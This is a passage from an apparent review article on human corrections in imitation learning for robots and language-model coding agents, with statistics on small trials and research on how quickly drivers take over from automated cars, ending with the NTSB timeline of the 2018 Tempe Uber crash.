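| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Success above 90%, throughput up by 50% |
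| Folding varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | 450 | 287 | Success below 90%, failures roughly halved, throughput more than doubled |
| Making a double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 | 429 | Success above 90%, failures roughly halved, throughput more than doubled |
| Assembling, labeling and stacking a box | 600 seconds | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | About 90% success at both folding and labeling, throughput doubled |

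In box assembly, throughput fell after the first round and doubled only after the second. Outside the measured tests, one robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. A factory used the assembled boxes for packaging.

The robot had to fail many times to reach this performance. If the espresso policy failed 20% of the time at the start and 10% at the end, it would have failed in roughly 80 of the 414 attempts it made alone. Failures in that task included dropping the handle that holds the ground coffee and spilling the drink. In box assembly, most failures occurred because the robot ran out of time. People reset the scene between attempts and could undo all of these failures. RECAP therefore improves on demonstrations by allowing the robot to fail while it learns.

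### What the corrections could and could not mend

None of these experiments trains the same policy on the same task with and without corrections, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the expert's corrections. In the T-shirt task, the robot learned only from its own scored attempts, which shows that a robot can become faster without corrections.

In another experiment, Amin and colleagues laid an orange T-shirt on the table in a position from which the starting policy often folded it wrongly. They counted a fold as successful only if the collar was centered and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. They describe this in the main text as learning without interventions, but their appendix lists 280 and 378 correction episodes for the same experiment, so it is unclear whether the policy improved from the robot's own experience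 alone.

Amin and colleagues see corrections as a way to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it would not find by itself. But they say a takeover disrupts the task, and even skilled operators can't keep the quality of their corrections consistent or improve subtle qualities such as overall speed. In T-shirt folding, the robot became nearly as fast as the person who had given the demonstrations, so useful corrections became difficult to give.

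Going from 80% to 90% success would by itself raise the number of successful espressos by only an eighth, so most of a doubling in throughput would have to come from shorter attempts. DAgger's theory doesn't account for the benefit of speed, because it assumes that the learner should always copy the expert. An operator working a robot by remote control may be slower and clumsier than the robot could be.

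Failed attempts are limited in a different way, because they don't show what the robot should have done. *Learning from Failure* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that estimates this without an expert's corrections. The system matches a moment in a failed attempt to a similar moment in a successful one, which it uses to propose alternative actions. A learned model predicts the outcome of each action, and a value function selects the most promising one as the new training target. The model and the value function both learned first from videos of people handling objects and then from robot data. The method still needs the robot's failed attempts, but an expert no longer has to watch for mistakes. Average success on seven real tasks rose from 40% to 81%.

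### Corrections during reinforcement learning, and in surgery

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced HIL-SERL, an earlier method that also combines corrections with reinforcement learning. According to *ReF-HIL* (2026), HIL-SERL stores demonstrations and interventions in replay buffers, collections of past experience from which the learner repeatedly draws examples. The learning is off-policy, meaning it can use actions that the current policy did not choose, so a person's interventions and the robot's own attempts can both improve the same policy.

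HIL-SERL and RECAP differ mainly in when and how the policy changes. HIL-SERL learns online, during practice, so a correction can influence later attempts in the same session. RECAP collects a batch of attempts and then retrains the policy with supervised learning. Amin and colleagues chose batches for convenience, and used supervised learning partly because common reinforcement learning methods are hard to apply to a model as large as theirs. Online learning could reduce how long a robot repeats a mistake, but the robot's behavior can also change during a session, which gives the operator less time to learn where it tends to go wrong.

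Surgery has far less room for trial and error. *SRT-H* (2025), a paper in *Science Robotics*, describes a surgical system trained on demonstrations and corrections. A high-level policy chooses the next step and puts it into words, and a low-level policy carries it out. Researchers tested the system on organs outside the body, where they could observe its mistakes without harming a patient. Such tests leave out bleeding, breathing and other changes in a living patient, so success doesn't show that the system could recover from a mistake during an operation.

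### Repeated rounds of correction

*I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) mainly compares corrections with an equal number of further demonstrations, a comparison missing from RECAP's experiments. They used HG-DAgger on a wheeled robot with two arms and a movable torso, and on a single arm fixed to a table. The operator uses small motorized arms, one for each of the robot's arms, that follow the robot's movements. Touching a grip gives the operator control at once, and letting go returns it to the policy. Because the small arms already match the robot's pose, the operator can correct it without first finding the right position.

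For each task, Ai and colleagues ran four rounds of 25 supervised attempts and retrained the policy after every round. For comparison, they trained another policy on the original demonstrations and 100 additional ones. The table gives successes out of 25 unassisted runs in the six real-world tasks.

| Task | Original demonstrations | With 100 more demonstrations | With 100 corrected attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
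| Hanging a mug | 6 | 17 | 23 |
| Inserting a peg | 7 | 12 | 23 |
| Preparing breakfast bowls | 1 | 19 | 24 |
| Packing books into storage | 3 | 13 | 23 |
| Making microwave popcorn | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Turning on a radio | 6 | 14 | 24 |

In total, the corrected policies succeeded in 142 of 150 runs, compared with 95 for the policies with more demonstrations and 28 for the original ones. The comparison controls for the number of added recordings but not for the time people spent on them. The operator controlled the robot for only part of a corrected attempt but had to watch all of it. A long task such as preparing breakfast takes about two minutes, and most of a demonstration repeats steps the robot can already do. The corrections concentrate on the steps where it still fails, such as picking up the second, smaller piece of bread.

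Ai and colleagues counted takeovers in training. Over the four rounds, takeovers per attempt fell by 63% and the time under human control fell by 72%, averaged over these six tasks and two simulated ones. The original policies would have failed in about four out of five real-world runs without help, so the operator was most needed in the first round. A takeover may have prevented a failure or repaired one that had already happened, and the total doesn't distinguish between these, so it isn't a count of failures.

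The two simulated tasks also show why RECAP labels the robot's own actions. A policy that copied everything from the supervised attempts, including the robot's actions before the takeovers, succeeded 88.0% of the time at taking a radio from a refrigerator. HG-DAgger, which copied only the corrections, succeeded 90.0% of the time. In a task with strawberries, the policy that copied everything succeeded 10.8% of the time, compared with 92.8% for HG-DAgger. Ai and colleagues attribute the poor result to the robot's inferior actions. RECAP can keep such data because it tells the policy which actions were inferior.

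Collecting corrections in several rounds also helped. With 100 corrected attempts in a single batch, HG-DAgger scored 80.0% on the refrigerator task and 89.2% on the strawberry task. With four rounds, it scored 90.0% and 92.8%, because later corrections could address the mistakes that the retrained policy still made.

### Letting the robot call the operator

In I3L the person decides when to take over, but in *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) a program does. The robot plans 100 actions at a time (action chunking). Five times a second, the program searches recordings of successful runs for moments that look similar to the current camera images, and checks whether the planned actions resemble what happened next in those recordings. If either the images or the actions match too poorly twice in a row, the program hands control to the operator.

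The policy keeps planning in the background while the operator works. The robot takes back control once its plans resemble the recordings again, but the match must be closer than the one required to keep control. As in ThriftyDAgger, the separate conditions prevent control from switching back and forth.

Tang and Zhi set these thresholds using six demonstrations held out of training. They first trained each policy on 30 other demonstrations, then added corrections from five successful attempts in each of two further rounds. They compared the result with manual takeovers and with ten more full demonstrations. The table shows averages over seven two-armed robot tasks, including folding towels and packing boxes, with 25 test runs per task.

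| Training data | Average success | Additional time under human control, per task |
|---|---|---|
| 30 demonstrations | 30.9% | – |
| Ten more demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 seconds |
| Two rounds of manual takeovers | 68.6% | 180 seconds |
| Two rounds of automatic takeovers | 80.0% | 123 seconds |

Tang and Zhi attribute the advantage over manual takeovers to when the correction ends. An operator often keeps control after the robot has recovered, which adds examples of steps the policy already performs well. The data came from attempts that eventually succeeded, so again they don't show how many failures occurred along the way. The times also exclude the minutes an operator spends waiting for the next call.

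They tested the switching itself in a task in which the robot opens the lid of a box. In ten runs they moved the box by five centimeters so that the robot's grasp would fail. The program called the operator in all ten of these runs and in none of ten normal runs. An adapted version of LazyDAgger called the operator in only 40% of the runs with a moved box, and interrupted 80% of the normal ones.

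However, a call counted as correct if it came at any time from when the box was moved until three seconds after the failed grasp. A system could therefore get a perfect score by calling the operator only after the robot had missed the lid. That is good enough for collecting training data, but in surgery a call three seconds after a mistake would be too late to prevent harm.

### Taking over before the mistake

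The timing of a correction affects both safety and what the robot learns. If an operator takes over after the robot has dropped a lemon, the recording shows how to pick it up and continue, provided the fall didn't damage it. A takeover before the drop shows a better grip but not how to recover. The trials above mix these two kinds of correction. In RECAP, for instance, an expert may show either how to avoid a catastrophic failure or how to recover from a mistake.

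Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, built PHIL (Proactive Human-in-the-Loop), a system to make early takeovers easier. The operator wears a headset that overlays the gripper's planned path on the real workspace, with one line for each of its two fingertips. The path covers the next 30 actions, or 1.5 seconds, and the policy replans every half second. If the path leads away from the carrot that the robot should pick up, the operator can hold down a trigger and steer the arm before it goes wrong.

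The preview sometimes gives little warning. The robot switches to each new plan immediately, so if the first movement is dangerous, the operator sees the danger only as it happens. The lines also show where the gripper will go but not whether an object will slip out of it.

PHIL also uses the plans that the operator rejected. During a takeover, the policy keeps planning from the robot's current position without carrying anything out. Each plan the operator still rejects forms a pair with the actions that followed in reality. If ℓ is the policy's imitation loss, which is high for actions it reproduces poorly, training minimizes

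−log σ(β · (ℓ(rejected plan) − ℓ(correction))),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β sets how sharply the two compare. With β = 1, the result is 0.13 if the correction's loss is lower by 2, and 2.13 if it is higher by 2. Training thus pushes the policy toward the correction and away from its own rejected plan. HG-DAgger does only the first.

With five corrected attempts per condition and the same type of policy trained from scratch as a starting point, PHIL's average success rate was 70.3% and HG-DAgger's was 44.0%. Starting from a large pretrained model, PHIL reached 76.9% and HG-DAgger 57.8%. But HG-DAgger's corrections came from an operator without the preview, so the two methods differed in both the timing of corrections and the way the policy was trained.

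Jiang and colleagues separated the two in another experiment with few demonstrations. The table shows their success rates averaged over four tasks, with 25 runs per task.

| Corrections | Copying the corrections (HG-DAgger) | Preferring them to the rejected plans (PHIL) |
|---|---|---|
| Five attempts without the preview | 37% | 31% |
| Five attempts with the preview | 40% | 54% |
| Three without and two with | 52% | 12% |

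Early takeovers alone made little difference when the policy simply copied the corrections, but they helped when training also used the rejected plans. In the bottom row, a mixture of corrections made plain copying work almost as well as PHIL at its best, but made PHIL fail most of the time. Copying may benefit from examples of both avoiding an error and recovering from one. Jiang and colleagues conclude only that the effect of mixing depends on the training method. Operators without the preview could also step in when an error merely seemed likely, so the experiment doesn't cleanly compare corrections made before a failure with those made after one.

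Early corrections had a clearer effect on unnecessary recovery movements. Policies trained on late corrections sometimes made these movements when nothing had gone wrong. Policies trained on the earlier corrections made with the preview did so about a tenth as often. Apparently, a policy trained mostly on examples of people repairing mistakes can learn the repair as part of the task.

All of these experiments measure the finished policy, so they don't show how many accidents a preview prevents during training. Measuring this would require counting errors during supervised attempts with and without the headset.

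A correction prevents more failures if it also applies in other situations. *OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the operator also explains the correction in words, for example that a mug should stay upright while the robot places it on a plate. The system infers a rule, and the circumstances in which it applies, from the explanation, the correction and the robot's movements just before the takeover. The policy doesn't change. Instead, when the circumstances recur, the robot considers several possible action sequences and chooses the one predicted to break the rule least. Five to eight corrections per task raised average progress on real tasks from 35.1% to 61.0%, and the rules carried over to new objects and scenes. If the rules are right, the operator doesn't need to wait for the robot to make a similar mistake in each new kitchen. But the robot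 still needs to recognize when a rule applies, and much of the work remains undone at 61.0% average progress.

### What twenty successes can show

Most of these trials from 2026 tested each finished policy 25 times per task, which is enough to detect large improvements but not to establish that a robot is safe. If a policy fails each run with probability p, and the runs are independent, it succeeds n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. For 20 runs, this probability is 5% when p is 13.9%, so a policy that succeeds every time could still have a failure rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. After n runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n at the same confidence level.

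| Runs, all successful | Highest failure rate compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The I3L robot that made popcorn in 25 of 25 runs could thus still have a failure rate as high as one in nine. For the tasks with 24 successes, the rate could be as high as about 18%. AutoIntervene never interrupted the robot in ten normal runs, but it could still raise a false alarm in up to one normal run in four. At the time limit of 200 seconds a drink, 13 hours of making espresso would amount to 234 drinks, and even if all of them had succeeded, the failure rate could be as high as 1.3%.

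Small trials also make similar methods hard to rank. When two policies each succeed about half the time in 25 runs, the difference between their measured success rates has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so a difference of less than about 28 points could easily be chance. In one of Tang and Zhi's tasks, manual takeovers led to 80% success and automatic ones to 76%, a difference of one run. Averages over several tasks are more reliable. In the experiment with the preview, PHIL averaged 54% success and HG-DAgger 40%, each over 100 runs, and the gap is about twice its standard error of seven points.

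These calculations account only for chance variation between runs. They don't reflect how much the result would change if a different operator provided the corrections or if researchers retrained the policy on new ones. They also assume that the robot will later face the same mix of situations as in the test, but a policy tested with 25 arrangements of towels may never have been run with a child's hand on the table.

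The same limits apply to safety during training. If an operator prevented every collision in 100 supervised attempts, the chance of a collision in the next one could still be 3%. Showing with the same confidence that a catastrophe happens in fewer than one attempt in a million would take about three million attempts without one.

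## Experiments with language-model agents

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In an agent, some of that text is commands, such as opening a file or running a test. A program carries out each command and adds the result to the text, and the model then writes its next turn. Most experiments on correcting such agents use software repair, where the agent gets a bug report and a copy of the code and must submit a fix.

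### Cloning a stronger model

Developers often train a weaker model by fine-tuning it, or continuing its training, on transcripts of a stronger model's work. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as behavior cloning, where the stronger model is the expert, the observation is all the text so far, and the action is the expert's next turn. Training minimizes the logarithmic loss, as in Foster and colleagues' horizon-free theorem. However, that theorem requires that the learner be able to represent the expert, and a small model may be unable to represent a much larger one.

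Covariate shift arises because each turn depends on everything the agent has already written and done. Suppose the agent wrongly concludes early on that a bug is in a particular file. Even if it hasn't changed any code, its mistaken reasoning is now part of its input, and the expert's transcripts may contain nothing similar. A driving policy receives ordinary input again once the car returns to its lane, but a language-model agent's mistake normally stays in its input until the end of the task.

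Scheduled sampling, which Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2015, was an early remedy for models that generate sequences. During training, it replaces the previous word in the recording with the model's guess, occasionally at first and more often as training progresses. But the next target word still comes from the recording. If the recorded sentence is "I had a great time" and the model guesses "great" as the third word, the fourth target is still "great", so the model learns to write "I had great great". DAgger avoids this problem by asking the expert for a new label.

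### Measuring the drift

*Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measures how far cloned agents drift from their expert in software repair, where an attempt can take up to 80 turns. The expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the two learners, with 7 and 32 billion weights, had already trained on its transcripts. The researchers picked ten problems and generated 50 attempts for each model. Another model converted the text up to each turn into 4,096 numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers.

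They then compared the learner's and expert's numbers at each turn using the Fréchet distance. For a single number with mean m and standard deviation s, this distance is

(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)².

The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then rose more slowly. Between random subsets of the expert's own attempts, the distance stayed very low. The learners were therefore entering increasingly different situations, although the distance alone doesn't show whether those situations were worse.

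More cloning may not make a learner act more like its expert in situations the learner reaches itself. Li and colleagues measured how much a 4B-parameter learner's token probabilities differed from its expert's in such situations. During cloning, the difference fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued.

### Handing over in the middle of a repair

To collect data from the learner's own situations, Lauffer and colleagues used what they call on-policy expert corrections:

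1. The learner starts the repair, and the expert takes over at a turn drawn at random between 0 and 30.
2. The expert gets the whole history, rewritten in its own command format, and finishes the task. Nobody tells it that another model took the earlier steps.
3. The researchers run the project's tests and keep only the attempts that pass.
4. The learner trains on the expert's turns. Its own turns remain in the text as context, but it doesn't learn to reproduce them.

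One attempt involved yamllint, a program that checks files written in YAML, a common configuration format. The program was supposed to skip certain files but didn't accept a list of their names. The learner spent 29 turns searching the code and rereading the same few files in short sections. After taking over, the expert read the rest of one file and found that the code accepted only a single piece of text. It wrote a script to reproduce the error, corrected the code, and ran the tests. This gave the learner an example it could train on of how to recover from its own unproductive search, which a transcript by the expert alone would probably not contain.

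Lauffer and colleagues let the expert finish the task, whereas in DAgger the expert only labels the learner's turns. This makes it possible to test the result, but many of the later situations then arise from the expert's actions. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that DAgger's no-regret guarantee doesn't carry over to their method.

### What the corrections added

The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. Lauffer and colleagues report relative improvements from corrections over cloning of 14% for the 7B model and 13% for the 32B model. The best 7B model solved 20.8% of the tasks. If the 14% refers to this score, the 7B model trained by cloning solved about 18%.

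The table shows the 32B results. "Full runs" are transcripts the expert produced alone, and "corrected runs" are transcripts in which the expert took over from the learner.

| Additional training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| About 2,000 full runs | 34.4% |
| 3,000 full runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 full runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 full runs | 40.0% |
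| Corrected and full runs, also training on the learner's turns | 31.8% |
| Corrected and full runs, without removing repetitive runs | 36.4% |

The reported 13% matches the relative increase from 34.4% to 39.0%, which compares nearly equal numbers of runs. The gain is 4.6 percentage points, or 23 of 500 tasks. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points, so the gain would not be conclusive on its own. Testing both models on the same tasks probably makes the comparison more precise, but the scores alone don't show by how much.

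The timing of the expert's takeover mattered less. With equal amounts of data, late takeovers (turns 16 to 30) led to a score of 32.6%, and early ones (turns 0 to 6) led to 31%. The difference of eight tasks is too small to establish that later takeovers are better.

### When success is a poor teacher

A learner could also train on its own successful attempts, without an expert. Lauffer and colleagues found that this made little difference to the 7B model but severely reduced the 32B model's performance. Including the learner's turns from the corrected runs also hurt the 32B model, removing nearly all of its gain. In the robot trials by Ai and colleagues, copying the robot's actions before a takeover greatly reduced performance in one of two simulated tasks.

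An attempt can pass the tests despite many useless steps. Lauffer and colleagues therefore removed attempts in which the agent repeated the same action three times in a row or issued at least 20 file-reading commands in a row. Such attempts made up only about 8% of the 7B model's data. Before the additional training, the model solved 13.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark. After it, the model solved 17% when the researchers had removed these attempts, but only 11% when they had left them in.

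*On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a report by the AI company Thinking Machines, suggests another cause. In one experiment, training a 32B model on its own answers made it worse at following instructions. The company attributes this to chance differences between each batch of answers and the model's usual behavior. Training on a batch changes the model slightly, so the remaining answers no longer come from quite the same model, and the errors accumulate.

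### Flaws in the benchmark

SWE-bench Verified has since turned out to be a poor measure of absolute ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. In one case, the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so they rejected correct solutions that used another name.

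OpenAI also found that all the leading models it examined could reproduce parts of some problems or solutions from memory. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but its later *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too.

These flaws matter less when comparing two versions of the same model, since both face the same faulty tests and have the same earlier training. They make it harder to interpret 40% as the share of real bugs an agent could fix. They also make a difference of about 20 tasks weaker evidence, because some solutions may pass or fail for reasons unrelated to their quality.

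### Scoring every token

In on-policy distillation, the learner writes the whole answer and the expert scores each token of it. If the learner gave a token probability p and the expert would have given it probability q after the same text, the score is

log(q / p).

The score is negative if the expert assigns the token a lower probability than the learner did, and training then makes the learner less likely to produce that token in that context. The negative of the average score estimates how far the learner's choices differ from the expert's. This estimate is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities.

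Thinking Machines illustrates this with a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan. The answer is zero because the ice melts, but the learner treated the puzzle as arithmetic. The table uses invented probabilities to show how the scoring works.

| Token in the learner's answer | Learner's probability | Expert's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word of an irrelevant calculation | 60% | 6% | −2.30 |
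| A number copied correctly from the puzzle | 90% | 95% | +0.05 |
| The wrong final answer | 97% | 97% | 0 |

In the real example, the expert likewise penalized words that began a wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong answer itself, which was predictable from what the learner had already written. The expert's score therefore measures what the expert would write next, which isn't always what would correct the attempt. Once a text has gone far enough wrong, the expert may continue the mistake.

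These scores are more informative than the single reward that reinforcement learning usually gives for a whole answer. Thinking Machines quotes results from the developers of the Qwen3 language models, who started with a cloned model that solved 55.0% of the problems in AIME'24, a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 hours. In its own test, run on its own training service, Thinking Machines raised a cloned model's score from 60% to 70% with about 77,000 further prompts. By extrapolating a trend, it estimated that more cloning would have needed about two million prompts in total.

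In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained a model by reinforcement learning, then used it as the expert for a copy of the model from before that training. The copy reached the same performance in seven to ten times fewer training steps. The company suggests that most of the effort in reinforcement learning goes into searching for a good strategy. The copy could skip much of that search only because the expert had already done it.

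On-policy distillation can fail even with a good expert. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports that the expert and learner need compatible ways of thinking, and that the expert must have abilities the learner hasn't already encountered in training. The method also needs the expert's token probabilities, which many commercial model providers don't release.

### Taking turns works better than either alone

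Mathematics problems need only one answer, but an agent has to act many times. *Muted Distillation* (2026) describes extending the method to agents by using the interaction history as the text before each response. Li and colleagues compared the method with cloning and two forms of shared control on 466 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The expert was a 30B model, and in both forms of shared control it labeled every turn, as in DAgger.

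| Training method | Who acts during data collection | 4B learner | 8B learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | The learner | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Cloning | The expert | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | The learner | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| One handover | The learner, then the expert | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style mixing | Either, drawn at random each turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

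On-policy distillation was only slightly better than cloning for the 4B learner. Li and colleagues explain that a weak learner working alone soon gets stuck, so the expert scores hopeless attempts. With shared control, the expert's turns keep the attempt productive. After about 3,000 training examples, the 4B learner solved 20% of a 100-task subset with DAgger-style mixing and 13% with on-policy distillation.

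The poor result for reinforcement learning is weak evidence about the method in general, because Li and colleagues used only 293 training tasks for it, compared with 2,338 for the others. In the final results, mixing beat distillation by about 18 tasks for the 4B learner and 17 for the 8B learner. The same ordering at both sizes is somewhat reassuring, although both tests used the same benchmark.

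### Learning to test chip designs

Feedback takes longer to get in chip design. Before manufacturing a chip, engineers write a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to a simulated version of the design. One aim is high coverage, meaning the inputs exercise as much of the design as possible. In *LLM4Cov*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B model to write testbenches, using a 30B model as the expert. A simulation takes seconds in academic work and sometimes hours in industry, so reinforcement learning would be slow.

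They also limited the agent's input at each step to the design, its latest testbench and the simulator's feedback, leaving out the history of its earlier attempts. This removes one source of covariate shift, since old mistakes affect the next step only if they remain in the testbench or the feedback. The expert passed 63.9% of the tests this way, compared with 59.5% when given the full history. Leaving out the history is less risky here than in most tasks because the latest testbench contains nearly everything the agent needs.

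Training took place in three stages:

- In the first, the learner copied the expert's testbenches and repairs.
- In the second, the learner wrote drafts and the expert repaired them. Zhang and colleagues concentrated on the drafts with the lowest coverage and kept the repairs that improved them most.
- In the third, the learner repaired its own drafts, and the simulator again determined which repairs to keep.

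The pass rate was how often coverage on 83 test designs exceeded a threshold set by human engineers, after up to three rounds of revision. It rose from 28.4% before training to 60.2%, then 67.0%, and finally 69.2%. The learner thus outperformed its expert. It had an advantage over a plain copy of the expert because the simulator removed the expert's unsuccessful repairs from the training data. For the first stage, the researchers had also given the expert a list of common syntax errors to avoid.

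Zhang and colleagues compared sources of training data, using the same number of simulations for each. Expert repairs of the learner's drafts improved the learner more than expert repairs of the expert's own drafts. The worst drafts were also more useful than the best or randomly chosen ones. But training in successive stages worked better than DAgger's approach of combining all the data. The researchers suggest that older examples dilute those most relevant to the current learner.

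Training on the learner's own successful work helped in the third stage, although it had harmed the 32B software agent. A likely reason is that the simulator scored each repair separately, whereas tests at the end of a long software repair don't show which steps were useful. The third stage added only 2.2 percentage points, equivalent to fewer than two of 83 designs.

### What is easier than with robots

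The expert in these experiments is another model, so labels require computing time instead of a person's attention. Li and colleagues could request a label at every turn, which would exhaust a human operator. The expert can also receive exactly the same text as the learner, while a robot's operator may see or remember things that its cameras don't record. Software usually waits between commands, so an expert could in principle check each one before it runs, without reacting within a fraction of a second.

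None of these experiments uses expert intervention to prevent harm. The expert takes over at random turns, scores text the learner has already written, or repairs a draft that has already failed. Zhang and colleagues seek out the worst failures because the learner learns most from them. In chip design, letting the learner fail is a reason to use a simulator, since engineers can't patch a faulty chip after manufacture.

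Failures do little harm because the agents work in a sandbox, a closed-off copy of the software that researchers can delete and restore. When Lauffer and colleagues collected corrections for the 32B model on 2,308 problems, about 870 attempts failed even with the expert's help, and the researchers could discard them. But resetting a sandbox undoes only what happened inside it. If an agent has network access, a reset can't take back an email the agent sent or recover a file it deleted on someone else's computer.

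## Studies of the people who supervise machines

In most of the robot trials, a late correction cost a dropped object or a wasted attempt. When a mistake is final, the expert has to take over early enough for the correction to work:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act + time for the correction to work < time left before harm.

A car traveling at 30 meters per second covers 75 meters while its driver takes 2.5 seconds to respond. Braking hard, at 9 m/s², it needs another 30² / (2 × 9) = 50 meters to stop. The driver therefore has to start responding at least 125 meters, or 4.2 seconds at that speed, before a stationary obstacle.

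A supervisor may have less time to react than a driver. Someone driving manually can brake on seeing stopped traffic, but a supervisor may wait to see whether the machine will brake. If the machine normally slows at 3 m/s², it needs 150 meters to stop from 30 m/s. If the car passes that point without slowing, the supervisor has 100 meters, or 3.3 seconds, before full braking must begin. If the machine normally brakes later, at 5 m/s², only 40 meters and 1.3 seconds remain. Abrupt driving therefore makes a machine harder to supervise, even if it never causes an accident by itself.

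### How quickly people take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined results from 129 experiments, which had 4,556 participants in total. Takeover time was measured from a request to take over, or a critical event on the road, to the moment the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 average times from these experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

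Part of this range reflects how much time the drivers thought they had. The longest average came from an experiment that gave them a 60-second countdown. Across the experiments, takeovers averaged 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. The table compares conditions within the same experiments, which gives better evidence of cause and effect.

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
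|---|---|
| More time available instead of less | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Watching or reading something without holding it | +0.29 s |
| A request to take over, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| A request by sound or vibration, compared with a visual one only | −1.41 s |
| The second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |

In human-gated methods such as HG-DAgger, the person receives no request to take over. At 30 meters per second, the 0.58 seconds that a request saves would be about 17 meters of travel. The effect of practice also suggests that people react faster in experiments with repeated emergencies than they would in their first real emergency.

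Only five of the studies used a real car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, with a much shorter average of 1.14 seconds. The averages for individual manufacturers ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. These averages cover only completed takeovers, so they exclude any drivers who never responded.

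Average takeover times also don't show that a few drivers take far longer than the rest. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, young drivers in dense traffic with no other task took 3.52 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, a common shape for skewed data, about one takeover in a hundred would take longer than 7 seconds. A car at 30 meters per second would travel more than 210 meters in that time.

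Liang and colleagues conclude that drivers take over better when a warning gives them somewhat more time than they need, but worse when it gives them far too much. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

### What happens after the driver takes over

Even a prompt takeover takes time to have an effect. Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on ordinary roads in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. The drivers' cars had Level 2 systems, which control speed and steering while the driver must still watch the road.

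Wang and Zhou measured danger by the time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A gap of 40 meters closing at 8 meters per second gives 5 seconds. In 2,031 takeovers, the gap was still closing when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it.

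When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system had switched off. That delay partly reflects how quickly the brakes slow the car and what the vehicle ahead does. It isn't a reaction time, because in about two thirds of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system switched off. Half of the conflicts with a closing gap ended within an estimated 2.1 seconds, but about a quarter lasted more than five seconds.

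### How long people can keep watching

Takeover experiments usually measure people who are about to face an emergency, but a supervisor may wait hours for one. People get worse at detecting rare events during a long watch, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Underload on the Road* traces this research to Mackworth's studies of radar operators in the 1940s and 1950s. Most of the decline occurs in the first 15 minutes, and performance then levels off over the next 30 to 90 minutes. The decline is more likely when the task demands little and the events are rare, as when someone supervises a machine that works well.

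*Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which target detection fell by 15% during 30 minutes of a monotonous task. This decline can lead to a more dangerous kind of inattention. According to *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, people in this state are prone to distraction and drowsiness, and drivers are likely to stop monitoring and do something else.

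The effect isn't always large. *Mind the road* found no overall difference in how quickly people in a driving simulator detected hazards during manual and partially automated driving. But over time, their responses slowed slightly under partial automation and stayed about the same under manual driving. Driving may help people stay attentive in a way that supervising doesn't.

### The crash in Tempe

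On the evening of March 18, 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber relied on the safety driver behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras. The table summarizes the timeline in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

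| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down toward the center console |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Changes the classification repeatedly and predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and begins a one-second delay before any emergency braking | Still looking down |
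| 1 | Continues the delay | Looks up at the road |
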